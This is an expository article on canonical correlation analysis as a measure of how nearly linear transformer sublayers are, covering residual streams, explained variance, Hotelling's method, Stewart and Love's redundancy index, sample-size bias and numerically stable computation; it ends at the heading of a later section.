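# Canonical correlation analysis as a measure of redundancy in transformer layers

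## What a transformer layer does, and three ways it can be redundant

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from 1936 that measures how well one set of variables can predict another using only a linear function. Researchers have applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, by taking the numbers that enter a layer as one set and the numbers that leave it as the other. The resulting score measures how close the layer is to a matrix multiplication. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) ranked the attention layers of several language models by this score and replaced the most nearly linear ones with a single matrix each, which made the models faster. People tend to call such layers redundant, a word that covers at least three different properties.

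### Token vectors and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for some large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks and a $d$ of 768, and Mistral-7B has 32 blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer, often called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the literature, "layer" can mean either a sublayer or a whole block.

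Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes another vector of the same length and adds it on. Write $x$ for the incoming vector and $f$ for everything the sublayer does, including the normalization step that most current models place at its entrance. The sublayer then turns

$$x \quad\text{into}\quad x + f(x).$$

The added part, $f(x)$, is the update. The sum, $x + f(x)$, is the residual output, which the next sublayer receives. A block performs this step twice, once with attention as $f$ and once with the feed-forward computation, as in the simplified equations of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

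Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus all the updates so far. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one sublayer adds stays available to later ones unless some sublayer cancels it by adding its negative.

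Elhage and colleagues also wrote that the stream has a deeply linear structure, which is easy to misread. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream is linear only in the updates, and that each update depends nonlinearly on the vectors before it. Adding a small vector to the stream at one layer changes every later update in a way that no simple formula predicts. The architecture ensures that updates are added to the stream, but whether a particular trained sublayer is nearly linear has to be measured.

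### What each sublayer can read

A feed-forward sublayer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix that expands it, typically to $4d$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function to those numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to $d$ numbers. It cannot move information between positions, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out, so its update at a token depends only on that token's vector.

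Attention exists to move information between positions. An attention sublayer contains several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. For the token at position $i$, one head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ (after normalization), $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed matrices, and the weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much each position contributes. With fixed weights this would be a linear operation on the whole sequence. But the head computes the weights from the vectors themselves, by scoring position $i$ against each position $j$ and passing the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. That makes the operation nonlinear.

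This difference affects what a linear fit can show. Erdogan and colleagues stack their data so that each row holds one token's vector, which means the fitted matrix receives only the current token. For a feed-forward sublayer, the matrix has the same information as the sublayer, and any systematic error comes from nonlinearity. For attention, error can also come from information the heads bring in from other tokens. A head that copies the previous token's vector exactly is linear as an operation on the sequence, but if neighbouring vectors are uncorrelated, no matrix applied to the current vector can predict any of its output. A good fit to an attention update is therefore a stronger finding than it looks, because it means that, on that text, the sublayer added little that could not be predicted from the token's own vector.

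### Why anyone wants to know

One reason is to save computation and memory. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length. The model also has to store intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. A single matrix needs neither the comparisons nor the storage. Replacing $m$ of a model's $K$ attention sublayers shrinks the key-value store to $(K-m)/K$ of its original size. Feed-forward sublayers use a fixed amount of computation per token. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) puts it at about $8d^2$ multiplications for the standard design. One $d \times d$ matrix needs an eighth as many.

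The other reason is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. A nearly linear sublayer is about the easiest kind to interpret, because a single matrix approximates it and researchers can analyze that matrix with standard linear algebra. Errors also matter here, because a researcher who wrongly concludes that a layer does nothing will misunderstand how the model reaches its answers.

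### Covariance and the best linear prediction

To measure linearity, researchers run text through the model and record, for every token, the sublayer's input $x$ and an output $y$, which can be either the update or the residual output. They then summarize these records in covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of the input,

$$C_{XX} = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu_x)(x-\mu_x)^{\top}\big],$$

has one entry for each pair of components of $x$. The entry is positive if the two components tend to lie above their averages together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relation. The diagonal holds the variance of each component, and the sum of the diagonal, the trace, is the total variance. The cross-covariance matrix $C_{YX}$ does the same for pairs made of one output component and one input component.

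From these matrices follows the best linear predictor, the map $\hat{y} = Wx + b$ with the smallest mean squared error:

$$W = C_{YX}\,C_{XX}^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_y - W\mu_x .$$

$C_{YX}$ measures how the outputs vary with the inputs, and the inverse of $C_{XX}$ corrects for correlations among the input components. The formula gives the solution directly, without training. The remaining error is uncorrelated with every component of the input, so no further linear adjustment can reduce it.

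The explained variance is the share of the output's total variance that this predictor reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(C_{YY})}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the prediction is exact, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average output. The normalized error, or NMSE, is $1 - R^2$. CCA uses the same covariance matrices but first rescales both the input and the output, and it gives a list of correlations between 0 and 1 instead of a single total. Both $R^2$ and CCA measure linear redundancy, which is how well a linear map can predict a layer's output from its input.

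The calibration data is the text used to produce the activations. It needs no labels and is often fairly small. Erdogan and colleagues used 256 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, while *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fitted its linear maps on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Whipp set aside a fifth of the recorded tokens for scoring. This is sensible because a matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries can match the tokens it was fitted on partly by chance.

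Explained variance depends on both the sublayer and the text used to measure it, because a nonlinear function can look linear over the range of inputs that the text produces. Changing the model can also shift that range. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing earlier blocks changes the activations that later blocks receive and makes the linear fits there worse.

### Small, linear, dispensable

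Many pruning methods, which shrink a model by deleting parts of it, look for layers that change their input very little. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vector going in and the vector coming out:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad y = x + f(x).$$

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) average the cosine similarity between a block's input and output over tokens, subtract the average from 1, and call the result Block Influence. They delete the blocks where it is lowest. *GatePrune* (2025) describes the same comparison between a single sublayer's input and its residual output. Cosine similarity measures a change of direction and ignores length. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for that reason, because measures that depend on length drift with depth.

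Linear redundancy can be measured with a linear fit or CCA. It does not depend on how much a sublayer changes its input. A sublayer can rotate every vector by ninety degrees and still be perfectly linear.

A layer is dispensable if removing or replacing it leaves the model's performance nearly unchanged, which is what users of the model care about. A removal experiment tests this by taking the layer out, so that $x$ passes through unaltered, or by putting $Wx + b$ in place of $f(x)$, and then measuring performance again. Removal and replacement can give opposite results. If the layer performing the ninety-degree rotation were removed, every later layer would receive vectors in the wrong orientation, but a matrix could replace it with no loss in performance.

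Many of these tests report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing evenly among eight tokens. In Llama2-7B, Men and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.60 for the intact model, 7.65 without the last block's attention sublayer, and 12.35 without that block's feed-forward sublayer.

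Some artificial sublayers show how far the measures can diverge. Suppose the input has many independent standard normal components, and that tokens are independent of one another. The measures' values follow from the definitions above.

| Update $f(x)$ | Cosine similarity of $x$ and $x+f(x)$ | $R^2$ of the update | $R^2$ of the residual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (doubles every vector) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
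| $-2x$ (reverses every vector) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.1\lvert x\rvert$, taken component by component | 0.995 | 0 | 0.996 |
| the previous token's vector | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |

Doubling is linear, and the update is as long as the input, but the cosine similarity between input and output is still 1. With the absolute value, the update is small and wholly nonlinear. A linear map explains none of the update's variance, because $\lvert x\rvert$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, but the residual output still scores 0.996.

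The last two numbers differ because, for any $f$, the best linear prediction of $x + f(x)$ is $x$ plus the best linear prediction of $f(x)$, so the squared error is the same for both outputs. Only the total variance in the denominator differs, and for $x + f(x)$ that total usually consists mostly of $x$, which a linear map can reproduce exactly. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports explained variances close to 1 between the outputs of successive blocks, and much lower ones after subtracting the input. A claim that a layer is "99% linear" therefore means little without knowing whether it refers to $f(x)$ or $x + f(x)$.

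Whether a layer is dispensable depends on what later layers do with its update, so it cannot be determined from any column of the table. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing block 16 of the language model OLMo lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets, even though the block barely changes the direction of its input. The paper also proves that for any positive score, however close to zero, one can construct a transformer in which the block with that score has the lowest score in the model, yet removing it reduces accuracy from perfect to zero. In this construction, later layers amplify the block's slight change, while other blocks make large changes in components that do not affect the answer.

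*Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process images and text, proves that a small average cosine distance between a layer's input and output guarantees a small difference on the task. The theorem assumes a limit on how steeply the best prediction of the answer changes as the vectors change, and the guarantee weakens with the square of that limit. It therefore guarantees almost nothing in the cases that Hinostroza and colleagues construct, where strong amplification makes the function steep. The theorem also concerns the best predictor anyone could build from each vector, whereas a pruned model must use its existing later layers, which training fitted to the original input.

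Hinostroza and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the loss directly, by removing each layer and testing the model. This is practical for a single layer. But in a model with 32 attention sublayers, there are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight to remove. That is too many to test, so a score computed from one pass over the calibration data is appealing.

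## Canonical correlation: whitening, singular values and the redundancy index (1936 to the 1970s)

Canonical correlation analysis began as a way to compare two groups of measurements on the same people or objects. In *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, Hotelling (1936) mentions mental test scores and physical measurements of the same people, and the crops and prices of several farm commodities. With $s$ variables in one group and $t$ in the other, there are $s \times t$ ordinary correlations between the groups, which overlap because the variables within each group are usually correlated too. Hotelling wanted a shorter list of numbers that described the relation between the groups as completely as correlations can.

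The list also could not depend on how a researcher described each group. For example, one researcher might record people's shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head, while another might record shoulder height and full height. Each pair of measurements can be calculated from the other, so both should give the same relation to the mental tests.

Hotelling looked for a weighted sum of the variables in one group and a weighted sum of the variables in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, and the two sums are the first pair of canonical variates. Repeating the search among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found gives further pairs, until there are as many pairs as variables in the smaller group.

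The paper works through tests that the psychologist Truman Kelley gave to 140 seventh-grade pupils. The correlations between reading and arithmetic were all weak.

| | Arithmetic speed | Arithmetic power |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 0.241 | 0.059 |
| Reading power | −0.055 | 0.066 |

The correlations within each group were higher, at 0.633 for the two reading tests and 0.425 for the two arithmetic tests. Hotelling obtained canonical correlations of 0.3945 and 0.0688. The first is well above any correlation in the table between a reading test and an arithmetic test, because the best weighted sums subtract power from speed. They are 2.78 times reading speed minus 2.27 times reading power, and 2.44 times arithmetic speed minus arithmetic power. The second canonical correlation was smaller than its standard error of 0.085. Hotelling concluded that reading and arithmetic involve one common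 mental factor and that these data give no evidence of another.

### The computation

For a transformer layer, the two groups are the $d$ components of the input $x$ and the $d$ components of the output $y$, and each token in the calibration data corresponds to one pupil. With modern linear algebra, the calculation takes six steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average input from every $x$ and the average output from every $y$.
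2. Estimate the covariance matrices $C_{XX}$, $C_{YY}$ and $C_{YX}$ by averaging the products $xx^\top$, $yy^\top$ and $yx^\top$ over all tokens.
3. Compute the whitening matrices $C_{XX}^{-1/2}$ and $C_{YY}^{-1/2}$.
4. Form the matrix $M = C_{YY}^{-1/2}\, C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1/2}$.
5. Take its singular value decomposition, $M = U \,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_d)\, V^\top$.
6. Read off the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge \rho_d$, and the directions that belong to them from the columns of $U$ and $V$.

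Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which all variables are uncorrelated and have variance one. To find the matrix that does this, write $C_{XX} = E \Lambda E^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them. Then

$$C_{XX}^{-1/2} = E\, \Lambda^{-1/2} E^\top .$$

This matrix expresses a vector in the coordinates given by $E$, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the result back. After this, a cloud of inputs that was long in some directions and thin in others is round.

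After whitening, every direction has variance one, so covariances equal correlations. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, $u^\top M v$ is the correlation between the whitened output along $u$ and the whitened input along $v$. The singular value decomposition finds the pair of unit vectors with the largest correlation, then the best pair perpendicular to those, and so on. It does Hotelling's sequence of searches in one operation. The singular values are correlations, so none exceeds 1.

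To use the directions on the original data, undo the whitening:

$$p_i = C_{XX}^{-1/2} v_i, \qquad q_i = C_{YY}^{-1/2} u_i .$$

The weighted sums $p_i^\top x$ and $q_i^\top y$ are the $i$-th pair of canonical variates, and their correlation is $\rho_i$. Any two variates from different pairs have correlation zero. With $d = 4096$, the cross-covariance matrix has almost 17 million entries, and in these coordinates only 4,096 can differ from zero. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, compare this to diagonalizing a symmetric matrix, because it is the simplest form that linear changes of coordinates on the two sides can produce.

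Hotelling reached the same numbers by a longer route. Setting the derivatives of the correlation to zero gave a polynomial equation whose roots are the canonical correlations and their negatives. For larger groups, where solving the equation by hand would take too much labour, the paper describes an iterative method that starts from trial weights and improves them by repeated substitution. Some software still uses a related form, in which the squared correlations are the eigenvalues of

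$$C_{XX}^{-1}\, C_{XY}\, C_{YY}^{-1}\, C_{YX}, \qquad C_{XY} = C_{YX}^\top .$$

Erdogan and colleagues print the whitened matrix in their main text as $C_{XX}^{-1/2} C_{YX} C_{YY}^{-1/2}$. With $C_{YX}$ defined as it is for the linear predictor, the middle factor should be its transpose. Because $X$ and $Y$ both have $d$ components, code that uses the printed formula would run without an error but return the wrong numbers.

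The correlations are always unique, but the directions may not be. If all $\rho_i$ differ, each pair of directions is fixed up to a common change of sign. If two correlations are equal, any rotation within the plane spanned by their directions gives an equally valid solution. If a layer is exactly linear and invertible, all correlations equal 1 and the directions are arbitrary. When correlations are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the directions a long way. Warrington, Mohammadinezhad Kisomi and colleagues, in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, treat stability as a requirement for interpreting the directions. A score computed from the correlations alone avoids this problem.

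### Invariance under linear changes of either side

Replacing $x$ by $Ax$ and $y$ by $By$, where $A$ and $B$ are any invertible matrices, does not change the maximum correlation. Every weighted sum of the old inputs is also a weighted sum of the new ones, with different weights, and the same holds for the outputs, so the search for the most strongly correlated pair covers the same candidates.

The algebra confirms it. The covariance matrices become $A C_{XX} A^\top$, $B C_{YY} B^\top$ and $B C_{YX} A^\top$. When these go into the eigenvalue form above, every $B$ cancels and what remains is

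$$A^{-\top}\big(C_{XX}^{-1}\, C_{XY}\, C_{YY}^{-1}\, C_{YX}\big)A^{\top},$$

which has the same eigenvalues as the matrix in brackets.

Hotelling also proved the converse, that the canonical correlations and functions of them are the only quantities computed from the covariances that remain unchanged under all such transformations. A measure of linear relation that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates on either side must therefore be built from the $\rho_i$.

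This invariance is useful for transformers because a layer that multiplies its input by any invertible matrix has canonical correlations of 1 between its input and output. But the invariance also covers changes that affect how well a linear replacement would work. Multiplying one component of the output by 1,000 leaves every canonical correlation unchanged but makes errors in that component count a million times as much in the squared error.

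Each transformation must also use only the variables on its own side. The residual stream adds the input to the update, which mixes the two sides, so the input's canonical correlations with the update differ from those with the residual output. For the artificial sublayer that copies the previous token's vector, the correlations are all 0 with the update and all 0.71 with the residual output.

### From correlations to prediction error

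An exact formula connects the canonical correlations with the error of the best linear predictor. That error has the covariance matrix

$$C_{YY} - C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1}\, C_{XY}.$$

From the definition of $M$, the product $C_{YX} C_{XX}^{-1/2}$ equals $C_{YY}^{1/2} M$. Substituting this gives

$$C_{YY}^{1/2}\,\big(I - M M^\top\big)\, C_{YY}^{1/2}, \qquad M M^\top = U \,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1^2, \dots, \rho_d^2)\, U^\top .$$

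The mean squared error is the trace of this matrix, which is the sum over $i$ of $(1-\rho_i^2)\, u_i^\top C_{YY}\, u_i$. Dividing by the total output variance gives the normalized error:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,(1 - \rho_i^2), \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i^\top C_{YY}\, u_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(C_{YY})}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of the output's variance that lies along the $i$-th whitened output direction $u_i$. The weights sum to one because the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the output space. The normalized error is therefore a weighted average of the $1-\rho_i^2$. It lies between $1-\rho_1^2$ and $1-\rho_d^2$, at a point that depends on how the output variance is distributed among the $u_i$.

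Hotelling's paper contains the case without weights. When the outputs are canonical variates, each has variance one, a linear prediction reproduces $\rho_i^2$ of it, and $1-\rho_i^2$ remains. All weights then equal $1/d$. The sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (1-\rho_i^2),$$

which is the CCA score, is thus $d$ times the normalized error in predicting the whitened output. For the actual output it is only an upper bound on the NMSE, since no $w_i$ exceeds 1, and Erdogan and colleagues rank layers by this bound.

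How far the two can differ is easiest to see with two variables. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with variances 100 and 1. Let the output copy each of them and add an uncorrelated part of variance 1:

$$y_1 = x_1 + e_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + e_2 .$$

The outputs have variances 101 and 2. The squared correlations are $100/101 = 0.990$ and $1/2$, so the canonical correlations are 0.995 and 0.707. A linear map predicts everything except $e_1$ and $e_2$, which have a total variance of 2 out of 103. The NMSE is $2/103 = 0.019$, and the weighted formula gives the same:

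$$\frac{101}{103}\cdot\frac{1}{101} + \frac{2}{103}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{103}.$$

The unweighted sum is $1/101 + 1/2 = 0.51$, about 26 times as large. Nearly all of it comes from $y_2$, which accounts for less than 2% of the output variance.

Two variations on the example show what the score leaves out.

| Output | $\rho_1$ | $\rho_2$ | CCA score | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1 = x_1 + e_1$, $y_2 = x_2 + e_2$ | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.51 | 0.019 |
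| The same, with $y_2$ multiplied by 100 | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.51 | 0.498 |
| As in the first row, but with added parts of variance 25 and 0.25 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.40 | 0.200 |

Rescaling $y_2$ doesn't change any correlation, but the share of variance that a linear map fails to predict rises from 2% to 50%. The last row would rank ahead of the first because its CCA score is lower, even though its normalized error is ten times as large.

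### Stewart and Love's redundancy index

Psychologists ran into the same discrepancy when they tried to interpret their results. A canonical correlation is the correlation between two weighted sums of test scores, and it can be high even when those sums account for little of what the tests measure. For example, an output might have a total variance of 100, with one component of variance 1 that copies an input exactly and the rest unrelated to the input. The first canonical correlation would be 1, but the input would explain only 1% of the output's variance.

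In 1968 Stewart and Love proposed the redundancy index to deal with this. It was meant to measure how redundant one set of variables is, given the other. Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) sets out the calculation for standardized variables, which have variance one. The loadings of a canonical variate on the output side are its correlations with the original output variables, and the mean of their squares is the share of the outputs' variance that the variate extracts. The index is the sum, over all pairs of variates, of this share times $\rho_i^2$, the fraction of the output variate's variance that its partner on the input side can predict.

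In Kelley's data, with arithmetic as the output, the first arithmetic variate has loadings of about 0.91 on speed and 0.02 on power, ignoring the sign, so it extracts 42% of the variance in arithmetic. Multiplying this by the squared canonical correlation, $0.3945^2$, gives 0.065, and the second pair adds only 0.003. The reading tests therefore explain 6.8% of the variance in arithmetic, a weaker relationship than a correlation of 0.39 might suggest. The index for predicting reading from arithmetic is only 3.7%, because the first reading variate extracts just 21% of the variance in reading. The index depends on which set one predicts, even though the canonical correlations are the same in both directions.

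This index is the explained variance $R^2$ under another name. Tyler (1982), in *On the Optimality of the Simultaneous Redundancy Transformations*, credits Stewart and Love with the suggestion and Gleason with the proof, in 1976. It follows quickly from the formulas above. The covariances of the outputs with the $i$-th output variate form the vector $C_{YY}\, q_i = C_{YY}^{1/2} u_i$, whose squared length is $u_i^\top C_{YY} u_i$. The share of variance that the variate extracts is therefore $w_i$, and

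$$R^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, \rho_i^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1}\, C_{XY}\big)}{\operatorname{Tr}(C_{YY})} = 1 - \mathrm{NMSE}.$$

The right-hand fraction contains no canonical correlations, and one can compute it without whitening the output or decomposing $M$, which raises the question of why CCA is needed. Tyler reports that Nicewander and Wood objected in the mid-1970s, and Cramer and Nicewander again in 1979, that the connection between the index and canonical analysis is somewhat artificial. CCA treats the two sets alike, while the index separates predictors from the variables to predict. The index stays the same under any invertible change of the inputs, but only under rotations of the outputs, since any other change to the outputs alters how the total variance is made up.

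Tyler did not regard this as a defect of the index. For prediction, it matters whether the predictable part of $Y$ is a large or small part of its variance, and Tyler pointed out that no index made solely from canonical correlations can take this into account. The CCA score is such an index. Full invariance is an advantage when the units of the output are arbitrary, as they are for mental tests. A transformer layer passes its output to later layers in fixed units, so the argument for ignoring scale is weaker there. But later layers can amplify a direction of small variance, so the fixed units alone do not show that $R^2$ is the better measure.

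### Redundancy analysis

One can also choose the directions to maximize explained variance. Johansson and Narayan (1973), in *Bimultivariate Redundancy Maximization*, wrote the contribution of a single weighted sum of the outputs to explained variance as the share of output variance it extracts multiplied by its squared multiple correlation with the inputs. CCA maximizes the second factor, while principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance within one set, maximizes the first. Neither generally maximizes the product, and Johansson and Narayan searched for the maximum numerically.

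van den Wollenberg (1977), in *Redundancy analysis an alternative for canonical correlation analysis*, gave a method that maximizes Stewart and Love's index. It finds weighted sums of the inputs, uncorrelated with one another, that explain as much output variance as possible. As Tyler presents it, the weights $g_i$ solve the eigenvalue problem

$$C_{XX}^{-1}\, C_{XY}\, C_{YX}\, g_i = \lambda_i\, g_i .$$

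The factor $C_{YY}^{-1}$ from the eigenvalue form of CCA is missing here. The method whitens the input but leaves the output in its original units, which is equivalent to taking the singular value decomposition of $C_{YX} C_{XX}^{-1/2}$ instead of $M$. Each $\lambda_i$ is the output variance explained by the $i$-th weighted sum of the inputs, and the total of the $\lambda_i$ divided by the total output variance is $R^2$. Tyler proved that the $k$ weighted sums with the largest $\lambda_i$ explain at least as much of the output variance as any other $k$. The matching output directions are the principal components of the prediction $\hat y$.

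In the two-variable example, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so the first direction explains $100/103$, or 97%, of the output variance. Multiplying $y_2$ by 100 changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 10,000, which reverses the order of the directions. CCA lists the directions in the same order both times.

The canonical solution came close to the directly maximized one on the real data that Johansson and Narayan tried. For 234 male students, they used three tests and a measure of socioeconomic status to predict college plans and two kinds of occupational interest. The first canonical correlation was 0.61, or 0.37 when squared, while all pairs together explained 18.0% of the output variance. The first canonical pair explained 17.1%, the first principal component of the outputs 13.6%, and the directly maximized solution 17.9%. They concluded that the canonical solution will often be close to the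 best one.

That conclusion rests on a handful of standardized variables. Standardizing gives every output the same variance, which removes much of the inequality that makes the methods differ. A neural network has thousands of activations, and they come in raw units. *Canonical/redundancy factoring analysis* (1981) later proposed a method that maximizes a mixture, set by the user, of canonical correlation and the two redundancy indices, one for each direction of prediction.

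### How many tokens the estimates need

All of the above assumes that the covariance matrices are known. In practice researchers estimate them from a sample, and the estimated correlations are too high because the best weighted sums also fit chance patterns in the sample.

Camille Jordan had studied canonical correlations in 1875 as cosines of angles between flat spaces, and Hotelling applied the same geometry to samples. In a sample of $S$ tokens, each component of the input or output is a vector in $S$-dimensional space. The weighted sums of the input components fill a $d$-dimensional subspace, and those of the output components fill another. The sample canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these two subspaces. In the worst case, $2d$ is greater than the number of dimensions available, so the subspaces must overlap, and every shared dimension produces a correlation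 of exactly 1.

Centring data from $S$ tokens leaves $S-1$ dimensions. With $d = 4096$ and 6,000 tokens, at least $8192 - 5999 = 2193$ estimated canonical correlations equal 1, even if the two sets are unrelated. With 4,097 tokens or fewer, every canonical correlation that can be estimated equals 1.

Larger samples still leave a bias, and its size follows from a limit theorem. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states the theorem and credits the first result of this kind to Wachter in 1980. For two unrelated sets of independent random numbers, the squared sample correlations spread out over a fixed range as $S$ and $d$ grow in proportion, and their histogram approaches a definite curve, the Wachter distribution. When both sets have $d$ variables and $S$ is at least $2d$, the mean of $\rho^2$ is about $d/S$, and the largest correlation is about

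$$\rho_{\max} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\Big(1 - \frac{d}{S}\Big)} .$$

This gives the following values for two unrelated sets of 4,096 variables each, where all true correlations are 0 and the true CCA score is 4,096.

| Independent samples | Mean $\rho^2$ | Largest $\rho$ | Estimated CCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2,048 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 3,072 |
| 65,536 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 3,840 |
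| 524,288 | 0.008 | 0.18 | 4,064 |

The last row corresponds to 256 texts of 2,048 tokens each. At that size the bias in the total score is below 1%, but a single correlation of 0.15 would still not be evidence of a relation. The largest correlation varies little from one sample to the next. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved that if very large values in the data are rare enough, these fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, a standard law for the extreme eigenvalues of large random matrices.

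Hotelling's standard error would be misleading here. For a true correlation of zero it is about $1/\sqrt{S}$, or 0.0014 with 524,288 samples, less than a hundredth of the 0.18 in the table. The formula assumes a large sample and true correlations that are all different. In the example with the pupils, Hotelling warned against comparing 0.3945 with the standard error to test whether reading and arithmetic were related at all, because if they were unrelated, both true correlations would be zero and therefore equal. A separate test by Wilks gave a probability of about 0.0001.

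The Wachter curve can also help separate signal from noise. Bykhovskaya and Gorin compare ten years of weekly returns on 80 cyclical stocks with those on 80 defensive ones. That is about 520 samples, so correlations up to about 0.72 would appear even if the groups were unrelated. Most of the histogram closely matches the curve, and they interpret the correlations beyond its upper end as signals.

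For a language model, all these figures are optimistic because tokens are not independent samples. Tokens from the same text share its subject and style, and attention computes each vector partly from the vectors before it. A sample of 524,288 tokens is therefore equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If that number were 65,536, the row above would apply, and chance correlations would reach 0.48. One simple check is to repeat the analysis with each input paired with the output at a token from a different text. Any remaining correlations come from the sampling and the general structure of text, not from the layer. Measuring the correlations on held-out tokens also guards against attributing chance correlations to the layer.

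### Covariance matrices that are hard to invert

Whitening divides by standard deviations, so it becomes unreliable when some of them are close to zero. Hotelling assumed that no exact linear relation holds among the variables of a set, but inputs to a transformer sublayer can violate this assumption. The layer normalization in GPT-2 subtracts the mean of each vector's components from every component. This creates an exact linear relation among the components, so the covariance matrix of the normalized input has no inverse. Linear relations that hold only approximately are harder to notice. Whitening multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.0001 by 10,000, along with any rounding error in it.

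Computing covariance matrices makes the rounding problem worse because it squares the data. If the standard deviations along different directions differ by a factor of 10,000, the variances differ by a factor of 100 million. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the smallest variances are lost in the rounding error of the largest. *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) describes this as a serious loss of accuracy in the standard method of the time and gives an alternative that never forms a covariance matrix.

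Their method starts from the centred data matrices, here written $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. A QR decomposition factors each of them into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a triangular matrix:

$$X = Q_X R_X, \qquad Y = Q_Y R_Y .$$

The columns of $Q_X$ span the same subspace as the columns of $X$, so $Q_X$ is a whitened version of the data, up to a constant factor. The singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$ are the canonical correlations, and multiplying the singular vectors by $R_X^{-1}$ and $R_Y^{-1}$ gives the directions. Björck and Golub showed that the sensitivity of the angles to errors in the data depends on the condition numbers of $X$ and $Y$, which are the ratios of their largest to their smallest singular values. Forming covariances would square these condition numbers.

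They also dealt with correlations very close to 1, which matter most for nearly linear layers. The cosine of a small angle hardly changes with the angle. At 0.0001 radians it is 0.999999995, which single precision rounds to 1. They therefore computed the sines separately, as the singular values of what remains of $Q_Y$ after subtracting its projection onto the columns of $Q_X$. The square of the sine is $1-\rho_i^2$, the quantity used in the error formula and the CCA score.

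Working directly from the data matrices takes more memory than working from covariance matrices. For 524,288 tokens with 4,096 components in single precision, each data matrix takes up about 8.6 gigabytes. A covariance matrix takes up 67 megabytes, and a program can build it batch by batch without keeping the activations. Computing the covariance matrices in double precision is often enough to control rounding error, and it still takes less memory than keeping the data matrices.

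Better arithmetic does not help when a direction contains hardly any signal to begin with. One response is to discard such directions. Intel's *Computing principal angles between two subspaces*, a recipe for its mathematical software library, orders the columns during the QR decomposition and uses a threshold to decide how many of them count as independent. Another response, in use since the 1970s, is to add a small constant $\lambda$, the ridge term, to every variance before whitening:

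$$C_{XX} + \lambda I, \qquad C_{YY} + \lambda I .$$

This guarantees that the inverses exist and limits how much whitening can magnify a weak direction.

Both remedies lose some of the invariance, because whether a variance counts as small depends on the units. In the two-variable example, a ridge term of 1 on each side lowers the first correlation from 0.995 to 0.985 and the second from 0.707 to 0.408, which raises the CCA score from 0.51 to 0.86. If all inputs and outputs were a thousand times larger, the same ridge term would have almost no effect. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so a fixed ridge term can change how the score ranks the layers. The NMSE is less affected because it requires inverting $C_{XX}$ but not $C_{YY}$, and it gives very little weight to output directions with very little variance.

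## Canonical correlation applied to neural networks, and the objections to it (2017 to 2021)

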